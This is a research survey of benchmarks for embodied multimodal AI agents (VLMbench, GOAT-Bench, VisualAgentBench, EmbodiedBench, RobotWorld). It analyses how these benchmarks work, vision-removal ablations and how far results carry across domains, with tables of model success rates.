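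VLMbench has 2,380 test set-ups with familiar kinds of object and 2,380 with new kinds, such as coral-coloured objects or a cross-shaped block. Zheng and colleagues tested their own model, 6D-CLIPort, which merges the camera images into one overhead view and predicts a series of gripper poses. They also trained one version with zeros in place of images and another without the instruction. In a further test, they gave the full model the true positions, so it had to predict only the angles. The table gives success rates in per cent. All columns except the fourth are for familiar objects.

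| Task | No images | No instruction | Full model | Full model, new objects | Full model, true positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 0.0 | 6.3 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 83.8 |
| Stack | 0.0 | 6.9 | 22.2 | 18.4 | 58.9 |
| Drop a pencil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 16.9 |
| Shape sorter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 12.3 | 18.0 |
| Pour water | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Wipe the table | 0.0 | 19.8 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 60.2 |
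| Use a drawer | 4.2 | 14.6 | 22.9 | 15.6 | 43.8 |
| Use a door | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 27.0 |

These scores date from 2022 and don't measure current models, but the differences between the agents show what the tasks require. The agent without images failed almost every task because it could not know where anything was. Its few successes with drawers came from bumping into them. In pick and place, the agent without the instruction grasped the right object 29.6% of the time, about half the full model's 58.3%, as expected if it guessed between two similar-looking objects. In wiping, the instruction barely helped, so the full model may have chosen between the two marked areas at little better than chance.

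Zheng and colleagues also gave the agents a good deal of help. They split each task into steps beforehand, told the agent when to open and close the gripper, and replaced its planned grip with a ready-made one if the two were within 5 cm and 10 degrees of each other. Even so, the full model was much better at picking things up than at the steps that followed. It took hold of the right pencil in 70.6% of attempts, but when it started from a correct grip, it got the pencil into the pot only 9.1% of the time.

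VLMbench suits trained robot policies, which are models that learn movements from demonstrations. Its demonstrations record every camera image and joint reading at 50-millisecond intervals, a format useful for training but of little use in a prompt. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate copy of 6D-CLIPort for each category, using between 80 demonstrations (doors) and 940 (stacking). The split between familiar and new objects also depends on having a training set. The only general-purpose part of 6D-CLIPort is CLIP, a network pretrained to match pictures with text, which helps encode the images and words. Yang and colleagues later adapted the tasks for general models in EmbodiedBench.

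### GOAT-Bench: one goal after another in the same building

VLMbench always gives the goal as a sentence, while GOAT-Bench (GOAT is short for "Go to Any Thing") can also give it as a picture. Khanna and colleagues give the agent five to ten goals in turn, each a category name such as "couch", a description such as "a black leather couch next to coffee table", or an image of the particular object. When the agent finishes a goal or runs out of actions, it gets the next one and continues from where it stands. In most earlier navigation benchmarks, the scene reset after every goal, so an agent had no use for what it had learned about the building.

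The buildings in GOAT-Bench are 3D scans of real interiors, 145 for training and 36 for testing. The benchmark runs in Habitat, a common simulator for navigation research. The simulated robot is 1.41 m tall and receives a colour image, a depth image and its position relative to where it started. It can move forward 25 cm, turn left or right 30 degrees, look up or down 30 degrees, and stop. It reaches a goal if it stops within a straight-line distance of one metre from the right object after at most 500 actions.

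A program generates each episode by picking the number of goals and then choosing, with equal probability, whether to specify each goal by category, description or picture. To write a description, the pipeline takes a good view of the object and the names and image coordinates of nearby objects, uses one model to identify the object's colour, shape and material, and uses ChatGPT-3.5 to turn all this into a sentence.

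This method can fail because an object that appears above another in a photograph isn't always above it in the house. *NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou et al., 2026) gives the example of a goal that described a dresser as "above the staircase handrail". The agent went upstairs because of this phrase, but the dresser was in the freezer room.

GOAT-Bench has three test sets, all in buildings that are new to the agent. One uses object categories from training, one uses synonyms of those categories ("sofa" for "couch"), and one uses new categories. The 3,919 goals in the comparison table of February 2025 cover all three sets. The 2026 papers discussed below use the set with new categories, which has 360 episodes and 2,669 subtasks (each a search for one goal). The subtasks use only 1,282 different goals, so each goal comes up about twice on average.

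#### Scores by type of goal

Khanna and colleagues compared two main designs. Modular GOAT builds a map of the building and keeps pictures of the objects it has passed, which it matches against each new goal. Skill Chain has three neural networks, one per type of goal, trained by trial and error, and keeps no memory from one goal to the next. With new categories, Skill Chain reached 29.5% of the goals and Modular GOAT 24.9%. Modular GOAT took much shorter routes, and its SPL (success weighted by path length) was 17.2%, compared with 11.3% for Skill Chain.

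The breakdown by goal type covers only familiar categories. Modular GOAT did better than Skill Chain on category names (29.4% to 25.8%) and on descriptions (by about five points). Skill Chain did better on pictures by about 15 points because it used a network trained to match different views of the same scene. Skill Chain's overall lead on this test set, 29.2% to 26.3%, therefore came entirely from the picture goals, and the average would have led someone to choose the wrong system for a robot that follows spoken descriptions.

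A third design, which used one network for all types of goal, reached only 16.8%. It represented every goal with CLIP, and Khanna and colleagues argue that CLIP captures an object's category better than it captures the features that distinguish one particular object.

#### Whether memory of earlier goals helped

Khanna and colleagues tested memory by wiping it after each goal. Modular GOAT's success rate fell from 26.4% to 21.2%, and its SPL almost halved, from 17.6% to 9.4%, so the map mostly helped it avoid searching the same rooms again. The single network's success rate fell only from 16.8% to 14.9%, which suggests that it had hardly learned to store the layout. It often kept exploring even when it had already seen the goal.

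Memory matters more in the strongest recent system, NavHarness, a harness that lets a general multimodal model navigate without further training. It keeps a map and written records of each search, including which places the model has ruled out and on what evidence. When a search makes no progress, the harness starts a new conversation with a note from the last one. Before the robot stops, a separate session of the model uses the camera images to check whether the robot has arrived.

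With Anthropic's Opus 5, the full system reached 81.5% of the goals. When Zhao and colleagues removed everything carried over between goals, it reached 66.8%. A long memory alone did not help. An agent that kept one continuous conversation across all the goals did worse (54.9%) than a plain agent that started afresh for each goal (58.9%), possibly because old goals and observations interfered.

The table compares four models on all 2,669 subtasks. The plain agent has simple tools for looking and moving, and no memory of earlier goals. "Whole sequences" is the share of episodes in which the agent reached every goal. All figures are percentages.

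| Model | Goals reached, plain | Goals reached, NavHarness | Whole sequences, plain | Whole sequences, NavHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 43.5 | 78.3 | 6.4 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 41.4 | 71.7 | 3.1 | 14.4 |
| Opus 5 | 58.9 | 81.5 | 5.8 | 28.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.1 | 83.7 | 13.6 | 36.9 |

On GOAT-Bench, GPT-4o with NavHarness scores 13 points higher than GPT-6 Astra without it, although Astra is two years newer. A GOAT-Bench score therefore reflects both the model and its harness. The four models' scores are also much closer together with NavHarness than without it.

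Astra succeeded at 83.7% of individual goals and completed 36.9% of whole sequences. If success at each goal were independent of the others, it would have completed a little over a quarter of the sequences, so its failures seem to cluster in certain buildings or episodes. A household robot that failed at some point in almost two out of three rounds of errands would still be hard to rely on.

#### Comparing scores on GOAT-Bench

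Other published GOAT-Bench scores are hard to compare because papers use the name for different tests. *HIMM* (2026) reports 72.8% on 278 subtasks, with one episode per building, and counts a stop within 1 m of the target as a success. *CGFM-Nav* (2026) also uses 278 subtasks but requires a stop within 0.25 m of a valid viewpoint of the object, which it calls the official threshold. *Ask to Evolve* (2026) also uses 0.25 m, but with 50 sequences and 372 subtasks.

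The smaller sample may matter less than the distance rule. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-4o on both sets and got 77.6% on the 278 subtasks and 78.3% on the full set. The original paper's one-metre rule measures a straight line to the object, so as written, a robot on the wrong side of a thin wall could pass. The viewpoint rule prevents this and requires the robot to stop more precisely. Most earlier systems also received the robot's true position from the simulator, while NavHarness estimates it from the camera, which makes its lead more impressive.

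*LagMemo* (2025) argues that the benchmark is a weak test of long-term memory because its episodes have about eight goals, many of them repeated and close together. It also argues that faults in the data make agents fail for reasons unrelated to their ability. Its replacement, GOAT-Core, is a checked selection of 480 subtasks with longer episodes. The complaint about length seems right, since Zhao and colleagues had to join ten episodes per building end to end to study how experience builds up over several simulated days.

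### VisualAgentBench: images with numbered boxes

A year after the text-only AgentBench, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *VisualAgentBench*, tested multimodal models in five environments:

- household chores in OmniGibson, a simulator with realistic physics (181 test tasks)
- obtaining items in Minecraft (116)
- apps on an Android phone (119)
- websites (165)
- repairing the styling code of a web page until it looks like a target design (165)

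In two of VisualAgentBench's five environments, OmniGibson and Minecraft, the agent acts through a body. These two account for 297 of the 746 tasks, or 40%, so an average over all five environments mostly measures performance on screen-based tasks.

#### Household chores and Minecraft

For the household tasks, Liu and colleagues adapted 45 activities from Behavior-1K, a collection of everyday chores, and placed each in several homes. One task is to move four beer bottles from a countertop into the fridge. At each turn the model gets an image from the robot's viewpoint, a text message about its last action, the names of the current room and the object the robot is holding, and a list of the rooms it can enter. It then chooses one of 20 commands, such as "move" or "grasp", and gives the number of an object.

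The bottle task takes about 17 commands without mistakes. The first bottle takes five, including opening the fridge, and each of the others takes four. The limit is 100 turns. An episode passes only if every goal condition holds in the simulator.

The model receives only the latest image, because long conversations with many images were expensive and 2024 models handled them badly. The prompt therefore instructs it to write down whatever it may need later, such as the number of a bottle it has seen, and these notes serve as its memory of the house.

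The numbered boxes make the visual part easier because they mark only the objects relevant to the task, and the agent cannot handle anything else. Liu and colleagues found that agents did significantly worse without the labels, even though the same models were good at naming objects in ordinary pictures. They had criticised an earlier benchmark for also listing the visible objects in text, which made vision less important. Their own boxes give away less than such a list, but they still leave the model less to work out from the image.

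In Minecraft, the agent has to obtain a given item, such as a cake, within 100 rounds. Liu and colleagues set up each world so that the task is possible. For the cake, the agent starts with three buckets and 64 logs, with wheat, sugar cane, cows and chickens nearby. It has six commands: craft, smelt, equip, return to the starting point, look up a recipe, and "execute". The "execute" command passes a short phrase such as "collect wood" to Steve-1, a separate model that controls individual movements in the game. A failure may therefore come from Steve-1 rather than the agent. The agent can also look up any recipe, so the tasks do not require it to recall them.

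#### Why the actions are high-level

Liu and colleagues chose high-level actions because, they argued, multimodal models are good at planning and at replying in text, while low-level control should be left to smaller, specialised models. Existing household benchmarks suited general models badly because Behavior-1K required agents to control the robot's joints and ALFRED required them to mark an object's pixels in the image.

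An appendix of the paper calls the 20 household commands "low-level", but nearly all of them are high-level in the sense used here. "Move" takes the robot towards an object, and "freeze" or "cook" changes an object's state in a single step. The exceptions are the commands that turn the robot by 90 degrees or tilt its camera. That leaves the model to look around, remember where things are, and put the steps in order.

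That sequence is fairly regular. To generate training data, Liu and colleagues used both GPT-4 with vision and a rule-based program they wrote, which breaks a task's formal goal conditions into subgoals and works through them one by one. The program solved 785 of 901 training tasks, while GPT-4 solved 87 of 464. The program had an advantage because it reads the goal conditions directly and does not have to interpret images. Still, its success shows that few of these chores need an unusual plan.

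#### Scores

The scores are from mid-2024 and only of historical interest. GPT-4o had the best average, 36.2%, with 41.4% on the household tasks and 55.2% in Minecraft. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly ahead in Minecraft (56.0%) and far behind on household tasks (24.3%), so the two models ranked differently in the two embodied environments. Open models scored 0% in early trials because they could not follow the instructions. After training on the 4,482 example runs that come with the benchmark, the best of them, InternVL-2, averaged 16.0%.

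*MMSkills* (2026) tests visual agents on the Minecraft tasks from VisualAgentBench, two sets of desktop tasks and the game Super Mario Bros.

### What "multimodal" means in each

The comparison table of February 2025 gives all three benchmarks the same tick under "multimodal", although the images do different jobs:

| | Images as observations | Other signals | Form of the goal | Help with seeing |
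|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMbench | Five cameras with depth | Joint and gripper readings | Sentence | Ready-made grip if the agent's own is close |
| GOAT-Bench | One camera with depth | Robot's position | Category, description or picture | None for recognising objects |
| VisualAgentBench (household) | One camera, latest image only | Text feedback, room, object in hand | Sentence | Numbered boxes on relevant objects |

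A goal image is harder to use than an image that serves only as an observation, because the agent has to decide whether two images, perhaps from different angles and in different light, show the same armchair or two similar ones. Among the embodied tasks here, only those in GOAT-Bench test this, in about a third of its subtasks. The styling tasks in VisualAgentBench also supply a target image, but the agent there has no body. Multimodal input can include more than images and text, but the three benchmarks offer little else. None includes sound. VLMbench records the torque in the arm's joints, which is the closest any of them comes to touch, but 6D-CLIPort does not use it.

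No task in the three benchmarks requires an agent to find a mug in an unfamiliar house and then work out how to grip it. The arm in VLMbench stays at its table, and the robot in GOAT-Bench navigates but doesn't handle objects. The household robot in VisualAgentBench moves around and handles objects, but through commands that take care of the physical details. All of these tasks take place in simulation.

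Benchmarks also rarely test whether an agent can tell what it has achieved. Chen and colleagues examined 64 benchmarks for computer and robot agents and found that only five assess whether an agent can predict the effects of its actions, and only three assess whether it can judge the outcome. VLMbench can end an episode as soon as the success conditions hold, so the agent need not recognize that it has succeeded. VisualAgentBench has a "done" command, but its household score depends on the state of the rooms.

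GOAT-Bench comes closest, because the agent has to decide on its own to stop at the right place. But a failure can mean either that the agent never found the object or that it stood in front of it and did not recognise it. Zhao and colleagues had to measure recognition separately. When they accepted every claim by Opus 5 about whether it had reached its goal, 82.6% of the records were correct, compared with 90.7% with the independent check. A home robot that wrongly reported success on one errand in six would cause trouble that GOAT-Bench's success rate does not measure.

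## Whether an agent needs the images to pass

Even when a benchmark supplies images, an agent can pass without using them if the accompanying text contains what it needs or if one answer is right most of the time. The "multimodal" column in the February 2025 comparison table only shows which benchmarks supply images. To find out whether an agent needs them, researchers have to test it without them.

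In a vision-removal test, researchers run the same tasks with and without images, keep everything else the same, and compare the success rates. The share of the score that the agent loses is

$$D = \frac{SR_{\text{images}} - SR_{\text{no images}}}{SR_{\text{images}}}$$

For example, an agent that completes 60% of the tasks with images and 15% without them has a $D$ of 0.75. A $D$ near zero means the images made little difference to the agent.

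There are two ways to test whether an agent needs the images. Researchers who train their own agent can train a second copy without images, as Zheng and colleagues did for VLMbench, to see how well it does from patterns in the data. With a ready-made multimodal model, they can leave the images out of the prompt to see how well it does with the remaining text.

### Blind agents in 2018

In embodied question answering, a task introduced in 2018, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and gets a question such as "What color is the car?" It is supposed to walk to the car, look at it and answer. In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018), Anand and colleagues tested models that never saw the house. The simplest one looked up the same question in the training set, or the most similar one by shared words, and gave its most common answer. The table compares this model's accuracy, in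 per cent, with that of the two best published agents at the time.

| | Start 10 steps from the object | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best published agent | 53.6 | 46.2 | 44.3 |
| Second-best published agent | 50.2 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| Look-up without images | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |

The look-up beat every published agent unless the agent started very close to the object. It worked because 927 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, and because some answers were much more common than others. For example, half of all bathtubs in the data were grey. The look-up worked even though the dataset's creators had already removed the questions with the most predictable answers.

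The images did contain useful information. When Anand and colleagues gave a model the last five images from a perfect route to the object, it answered 56.5% of the questions correctly, eight percentage points more than the look-up. The published agents, which had to find their own way to the object, lost this advantage.

In *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019), a blind model again gave the most correct answers but navigated no better than chance, while the sighted agents came much closer to the object. This is good evidence that the sighted agents used the images to navigate, but weaker evidence that they used them to answer.

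Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, applied the same idea to navigation. They wrote the agent's choice of action as

$$a_t \leftarrow \mathcal{M}(\mathcal{V}_t, \mathcal{L}, a_{t-1}; W)$$

where $\mathcal{V}_t$ is the current image, $\mathcal{L}$ the instruction, $a_{t-1}$ the previous action and $W$ the list of moves that are possible at that moment. To remove an input, they replaced it with zeros and left the rest of the model as it was.

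In one of their benchmarks, Room-to-Room, the agent follows a written route through scans of real homes. Thomason and colleagues trained agents for it in two ways. In the first, the agent followed the correct route during training whatever action it predicted. In the second, it followed its own choices and learned which move would have put it back on the shortest path. The success rates in unfamiliar homes, in per cent, were:

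| | Trained on the correct route | Trained on its own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 19.6 | 21.8 |
| No images | 22.1 | 13.9 |
| No images and no instruction | 17.1 | 3.2 |
| Simple hand-written rule | 16.3 | 16.3 |

With the first training method, the agent did slightly better without images than with them. It could get the order of moves from instructions such as "walk past the bar and turn right", and it could learn patterns from the training data, such as not turning left just after turning right. With the second method, removing the images cut the agent's score by more than a third. Both methods were tested on the same benchmark, so the effect of removing images depends on the agent and its training as well as on the tasks.

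A benchmark can also prevent such shortcuts by design. Thomason and colleagues tested a third dataset, whose creators had arranged objects at random so that every answer to a question such as "Is there a mug in the room?" would be equally likely. A model given only the question got 41.7% right, the same as guessing, and 88.3% when also given a map of the objects' true positions. Thomason and colleagues recommend that researchers always report two extra runs, one without images and one without language.

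### What EmbodiedBench sends to the model

Yang and colleagues ran the second form of the test on EmbodiedBench, whose four environments differ in how much the text reveals. EB-ALFRED has the household tasks described earlier. In EB-Habitat, a robot moves objects between pieces of furniture. In EB-Navigation, a robot approaches a named object, and in EB-Manipulation, a robot arm works at a table.

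| Environment | Image | Objects in the text | Text feedback | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | Robot's viewpoint | List of 171 to 298 actions that names them | Whether the action worked, and possible reasons for failure | 10 (7 for long tasks) |
| EB-Habitat | Robot's viewpoint | Fixed list of 70 actions that names 33 objects and 16 places | Similar to EB-ALFRED | 10 |
| EB-Navigation | Robot's viewpoint | Only the target in the instruction | Whether the move worked, and what blocked it | 3 |
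| EB-Manipulation | Front view with numbered boxes around objects | Coordinates of each object, without its name | Whether the action was valid | 2 to 8 |

In EB-Habitat, the robot can only go to furniture and fixtures, such as the sofa or the refrigerator, so it has to search for a wrench by visiting places where the wrench might be. In EB-ALFRED, the command "find a knife" takes the robot straight to a knife.

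EB-Navigation has eight commands: a 25-centimetre move in each of four directions, a 90-degree turn either way, and a 30-degree tilt of the camera up or down. The robot gets no information about its position.

In EB-Manipulation, the prompt might list "object 3" at [50, 42, 17] and "object 5" at [70, 43, 17] without identifying them as a green star and a yellow container. To match the star to its coordinates, the model has to find it in the image and read the number on its box.

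### GPT-4o with and without images

Yang and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, in all four environments. The table gives their success rates in per cent.

| Environment | Tasks | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, no images | GPT-4o-mini, images | GPT-4o-mini, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 300 | 56.3 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| EB-Habitat | 300 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
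| EB-Navigation | 300 | 57.7 | 17.4 | 32.8 | 8.3 |
| EB-Manipulation | 228 | 28.9 | 16.2 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

The figures for both models first appeared in February 2025 and are unchanged in the conference version of July 2025. Yang and colleagues revised some other scores, such as the navigation score of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which fell from 45.0% to 40.0%. The scores are now out of date as measures of ability, but the differences between the runs still show what the tasks demand.

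Without images, GPT-4o lost 70% of its navigation score and 44% of its manipulation score. In the first two environments, which had 300 tasks each, it completed five more tasks without images in the first and nine more with images in the second. With 300 tasks, chance alone can easily shift a success rate by three points, so neither difference means much.

Yang and colleagues report that removing the images lowers scores on low-level tasks by 40% to 70%. This holds for GPT-4o but not for the smaller model, which completed 11 manipulation tasks with images and 15 without. The smaller model was so weak at these tasks even with images that removing them could hardly lower its score.

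#### Household and rearrangement tasks

The inputs explain most of this pattern. In EB-ALFRED, text mattered more than images. On the basic household tasks, GPT-4o lost ten points without the text feedback and only two without the images.

Even when an instruction describes objects by their appearance, an agent can sometimes identify them from the text alone. One EB-Habitat instruction asks for "a small red object with green top" and a large grey piece of furniture with a backrest. The action list includes a strawberry and a sofa, which are the obvious candidates. Without images, GPT-4o completed 74% of the 50 EB-Habitat tasks that describe things by their appearance, compared with 68% with images. On the corresponding household tasks, it scored 52% without images and 46% with them. These tasks were meant to test visual perception, so the results cast doubt on how well they do.

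The worked examples also reveal information. In one, the robot has to put a toy aeroplane and a bowl on "the black table", and the plan shows that this is table 1. If the same furniture appears in the test rooms, a model can learn the furniture's colour from the prompt.

However, images did help in one group of EB-Habitat tasks, although the benchmark's average doesn't show it. When the robot had to move several objects, GPT-4o succeeded in 64% of the tasks with images and 36% without. This is probably because a robot without images has to search by trial and error, for example by going to a counter and trying to pick up the wrench. Each failed attempt uses up part of the step budget and counts towards the limit on invalid actions.

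#### Navigation and manipulation

The text input in EB-Navigation never includes the target's location. When the target was out of view at the start, GPT-4o reached it in 33 of 60 tasks with images and in none without them. But it completed 52 of the other 240 tasks without images. The target is usually visible at the start of these tasks, so moving forwards will sometimes bring the robot close enough.

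The 16.2% success rate in manipulation without images looks surprising, because the model has no way of knowing which object is which. In the original VLMbench, the agent without images scored 0% on all four of the task types that EB-Manipulation uses. The two agents are very different, but only the one in EB-Manipulation is given the objects' coordinates.

A model can use the coordinates to narrow down its guesses without seeing the images. One worked example lists four objects, three at a height of 17 and one at 37. The tall one is a shape sorter (a box with holes of different shapes), which leaves three stars of different colours to choose from. A random guess would be right a third of the time, and the model could then copy the movements from the example. GPT-4o may have gained much of its score without images in this way.

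### What an unchanged score can mean

If an agent does equally well without images, the task may not need sight, or the agent may see too poorly for images to help. Yang and colleagues' recommendations reflect both possibilities. They recommend that benchmarks pay more attention to low-level tasks, which makes sense if the high-level ones don't need sight. They also call for better methods of using images in high-level tasks, which would be worthwhile only if images could improve performance on them.

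The test does settle one thing. When an agent passes a task without images, the task can be passed without images, apart from lucky guesses. GPT-4o's 58.0% is therefore roughly a minimum for the share of EB-ALFRED tasks that do not need sight. The other 42% could be tasks that need sight, or tasks that GPT-4o could not plan. Four further runs would help to tell the two readings apart:

| Further run | Result that points to the task | Result that points to the model |
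|---|---|---|
| Replace the image with an accurate description in text | Score stays the same | Score rises |
| Ask the model questions about the same images | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
| Repeat the test with a model that sees better | Still no difference between the runs | Images now help |
| Send images from a different room | Score falls, so the model was looking | Score stays the same, so the model ignored them |

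If the score stays the same in the last run, the model didn't use the images, but a better model might have found them useful.

EmbodiedBench examines ten of GPT-4o's failures from each group of tasks. In EB-ALFRED, it attributes 4% of the errors to perception and the rest to failures of reasoning and planning, such as leaving out a step. This suggests that better perception would not have raised the score much. The analysis relies on the model's own written description of each image, so it could miss cases where the model described the scene correctly but overlooked something important.

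In EB-Manipulation, perception accounted for 33% of the errors, and the most common of these was mistaking one object for another. Of the 36 tasks that describe objects by colour or shape, GPT-4o completed seven with images and seven without. These tasks plainly need the images, because the text doesn't say which object is which, so GPT-4o evidently recognised objects too poorly to benefit from them. In navigation, drawing a single box around the target raised its success rate on the basic tasks from 61.7% to 68.3%, which also points to weak recognition.

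The two readings fit different parts of the benchmark. Agents can do most of the household tasks without images, but they need them for the manipulation tasks, where GPT-4o's vision was not good enough.

### Evidence from newer models

Several results on models from 2025 and 2026 bear on the question, but none repeats the EmbodiedBench comparison. *NavBench* (Qiao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) separately tests whether a model understands a navigation task, for example whether it can estimate how much of the route it has covered. This test is similar to the second run in the table, as is the measurement of how reliably Opus 5 recognised its goal in GOAT-Bench.

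*VLN-MME* (Zhao, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on navigation in scanned homes. At each step, the model gets four photographs that together cover the full circle around it, with numbers marking the directions it can take. When GPT-5 had to find a named type of object, it came within three metres of one in 79.0% of episodes but ended there in only 48.0%. In the other 31% of episodes, it got close enough to succeed and then moved away. It may not have recognised the object, or it may have misjudged the distance. In either case, a better plan would not have prevented the failure.

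GPT-5's success rate on detailed routes fell from 38.5% to 36.0% when it was asked to reason step by step. Zhao, Zhou and Wu conclude that the models follow instructions well but understand three-dimensional space poorly. Their tests date from the GPT-5 generation, and newer models have since controlled real robots with some success.

#### The flower and the vase

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the controller of eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid. The model had no demonstrations and no training on these robots. It received notes written by people, for example on joint limits and camera positions, and had to produce the movements without ready-made commands such as "pick" or "insert". It placed rigid objects correctly in 17 of 18 trials.

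One task was to put a flower into a vase. The gripper held the stem from above, so the robot's wrist camera couldn't see the opening of the vase below the flower. The robot had one arm, so this camera gave the only close-up view. The model never saw the opening during the attempt and dropped the flower beside the vase.

A second robot had two arms, each with a wrist camera. The arm holding the flower had the same blind spot, so the model moved the other arm until its camera pointed at the opening, and then inserted the flower. No one had shown it an example of this. Recorded demonstrations would not have helped much, because people who steer a robot by hand usually watch the scene with their own eyes and so rarely move a camera to see past an obstacle.

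This is the closest thing to a vision-removal test on a real robot with a current model. The same model failed when it could not see the decisive spot and succeeded when it could. The comparison covers very few trials and uses two different robots, so the second arm may have helped in other ways. But the model also took extra steps to get an image, which is evidence that it used images, since those steps would otherwise have served no purpose.

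The case also shows that the results of vision-removal tests can quickly become outdated. In 2025, Yang and colleagues found that a second camera view lowered GPT-4o's scores in navigation and manipulation, apparently because the model could not combine the two images. A year later, a model from the same company chose its own second view and used it. EB-Manipulation would not test this ability, because its standard set-up has one fixed camera in front of the table.

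### Touch, force and sound

Researchers can test whether an agent needs a signal by removing it, but only if the benchmark supplies that signal. None of EmbodiedBench's four environments supplies touch, force or sound, so its scores cannot show whether an agent would need them. EB-Manipulation also omits the joint torques that VLMbench provides.

The lack of these signals can end a task on a real robot. The Astra team also used a two-armed robot with five-fingered hands, whose finger joints stalled under load while the model repeatedly tried to grasp an object. A person would have felt the resistance and let go. The model had no direct reading of the load, and its only protection was a temperature limit it had set. The attempt stopped when the hand reached that limit, 62 °C. On another robot, an overheated motor in the torso ended both attempts to collect flowers.

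Images are a poor substitute for touch. In a simulated task of hanging mugs on pegs, the model treated a mug as hung because its handle overlapped a peg in the camera image. It had not checked that the peg went through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. When the model tried to pick the mug up again, it treated the mug as grasped because its fingers had closed, although they had touched nothing. A simple contact sensor in the fingertips would have exposed the second mistake.

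The tasks that depend most on contact were also among the hardest for Astra on real robots. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug across three robots. On one robot, two of the three attempts ended when the arm's joints registered a collision and shut down. Force readings might have helped the model detect the contact earlier and correct its position. However, inserting a plug also requires very precise vision and movement, and only paired trials with and without force readings could show how much each factor contributes to the failures.

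There is less evidence on sound. The same team built a simulated flat in which the robot is supposed to notice problems that nobody mentions, such as a running tap. The robot has cameras and can sense the position of its joints, but it has no microphone, so it has to be facing the tap to notice a problem that a person would hear from the next room.

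## How far a result in one domain carries to another

Without images, GPT-4o did about as well on EmbodiedBench's household tasks as it did with them, but it lost 70% of its navigation score. A researcher who tested only the household tasks and assumed the result carried over would have been wrong about navigation. Most benchmarks for embodied agents cover a single domain, so the value of their scores depends partly on how often a result from one domain holds in another.

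### Four things that can vary

Two domains can differ in several respects at once. Suppose an agent reliably puts a cold apple slice on the table in a simulated kitchen, using commands such as "find an apple". A new test could change any of the following:

| What changes | Example of a new test |
|---|---|
| Kind of task | Finding one particular armchair |
| Setting | Cooling a sample in a laboratory |
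| Robot body | Doing the same chore with a humanoid robot, which can fall over |
| Action level | Doing the same chore by choosing positions for the gripper |

To find out why an agent fails a new test, researchers would have to change one of these four factors and keep the other three fixed, which few benchmarks allow.

Of the eleven earlier benchmarks in Yang and colleagues' February 2025 comparison table, six are for household tasks, two are for manipulation, one is for navigation, and two mix household tasks with games and the web. These labels use "domain" in two senses, because a household is a setting while manipulation and navigation are kinds of task. The table has no column for the robot's body.

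Eight of the eleven benchmarks use only high-level actions, including all six household benchmarks. The manipulation and navigation benchmarks use low-level actions. A model that scores well on household tasks and poorly on manipulation might be bad at handling objects, or only at giving low-level commands. EmbodiedBench also uses high-level actions in its two household environments and low-level actions in the other two. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) criticises it for this, and criticises VLMbench and GOAT-Bench for testing isolated skills.

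The household benchmarks also overlap, since ALFWorld, AgentBench and LoTa-Bench all use tasks from ALFRED, but results from one may not hold in another. *RoboAgent* (2026) points out that ALFWorld makes an agent search for objects and tests it partly in rooms that ALFRED's training tasks don't use, while EB-ALFRED does neither. A high score on EB-ALFRED is therefore weak evidence that an agent can search an unfamiliar house.

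In EmbodiedBench, two models swapped ranks between two household environments that both use high-level actions. Gemini 2.0 Flash led Qwen-VL-Max by 11 points in EB-ALFRED (52.3% to 41.3%) but trailed it by three in EB-Habitat (42.3% to 45.3%). Each environment has 300 tasks, so an 11-point lead is unlikely to disappear by chance alone. Both models are long out of date.

### RobotWorld: arms, legs, cars and drones

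RobotWorld (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a different team than EmbodiedBench, has 84 simulated tasks from 20 earlier projects. They cover manipulation, mobile manipulation (an arm on a moving base), locomotion (mostly walking and balancing), driving and flight. The success checks vary with the task. In a reverse-parking task, for example, the car must enter the space backwards, stay within the boundaries and end up in the right place.

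In autumn 2026, Yang, Li and colleagues gave five models one attempt at each task. The simulation paused while the models reasoned, and they sent commands directly to the robots. The table shows how many tasks each model completed.

| Domain | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | At least one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 38 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
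| Mobile manipulation | 20 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Locomotion | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Driving | 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Flight | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 84 | 16 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 21 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have similar totals (19.0% and 15.5%) but succeeded at different tasks. Astra plugged in a charger and stacked blocks in a given order. Opus 5.5 kept a four-legged robot upright when it was pushed and hovered a drone carrying a hanging load. When juggling a ball with a drone, both models calculated how the drone would move, but Astra hit the ball three times before it fell too low, while Opus 5.5 hit it 15 times.

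Yang, Li and colleagues also grouped the tasks by what they demand, with some tasks in several groups. Astra completed 13 of the 45 tasks that require a particular position or route, and Opus 5.5 completed six. Of the 41 tasks with difficult contact, such as insertion or pouring, Astra completed six and Opus 5.5 completed one. Opus 5.5 did better on the other two groups. It completed four of the 20 tasks that require continuous balance or tracking, and Astra completed one. Of the seven tasks that involve moving targets, Opus 5.5 completed four and Astra completed two.

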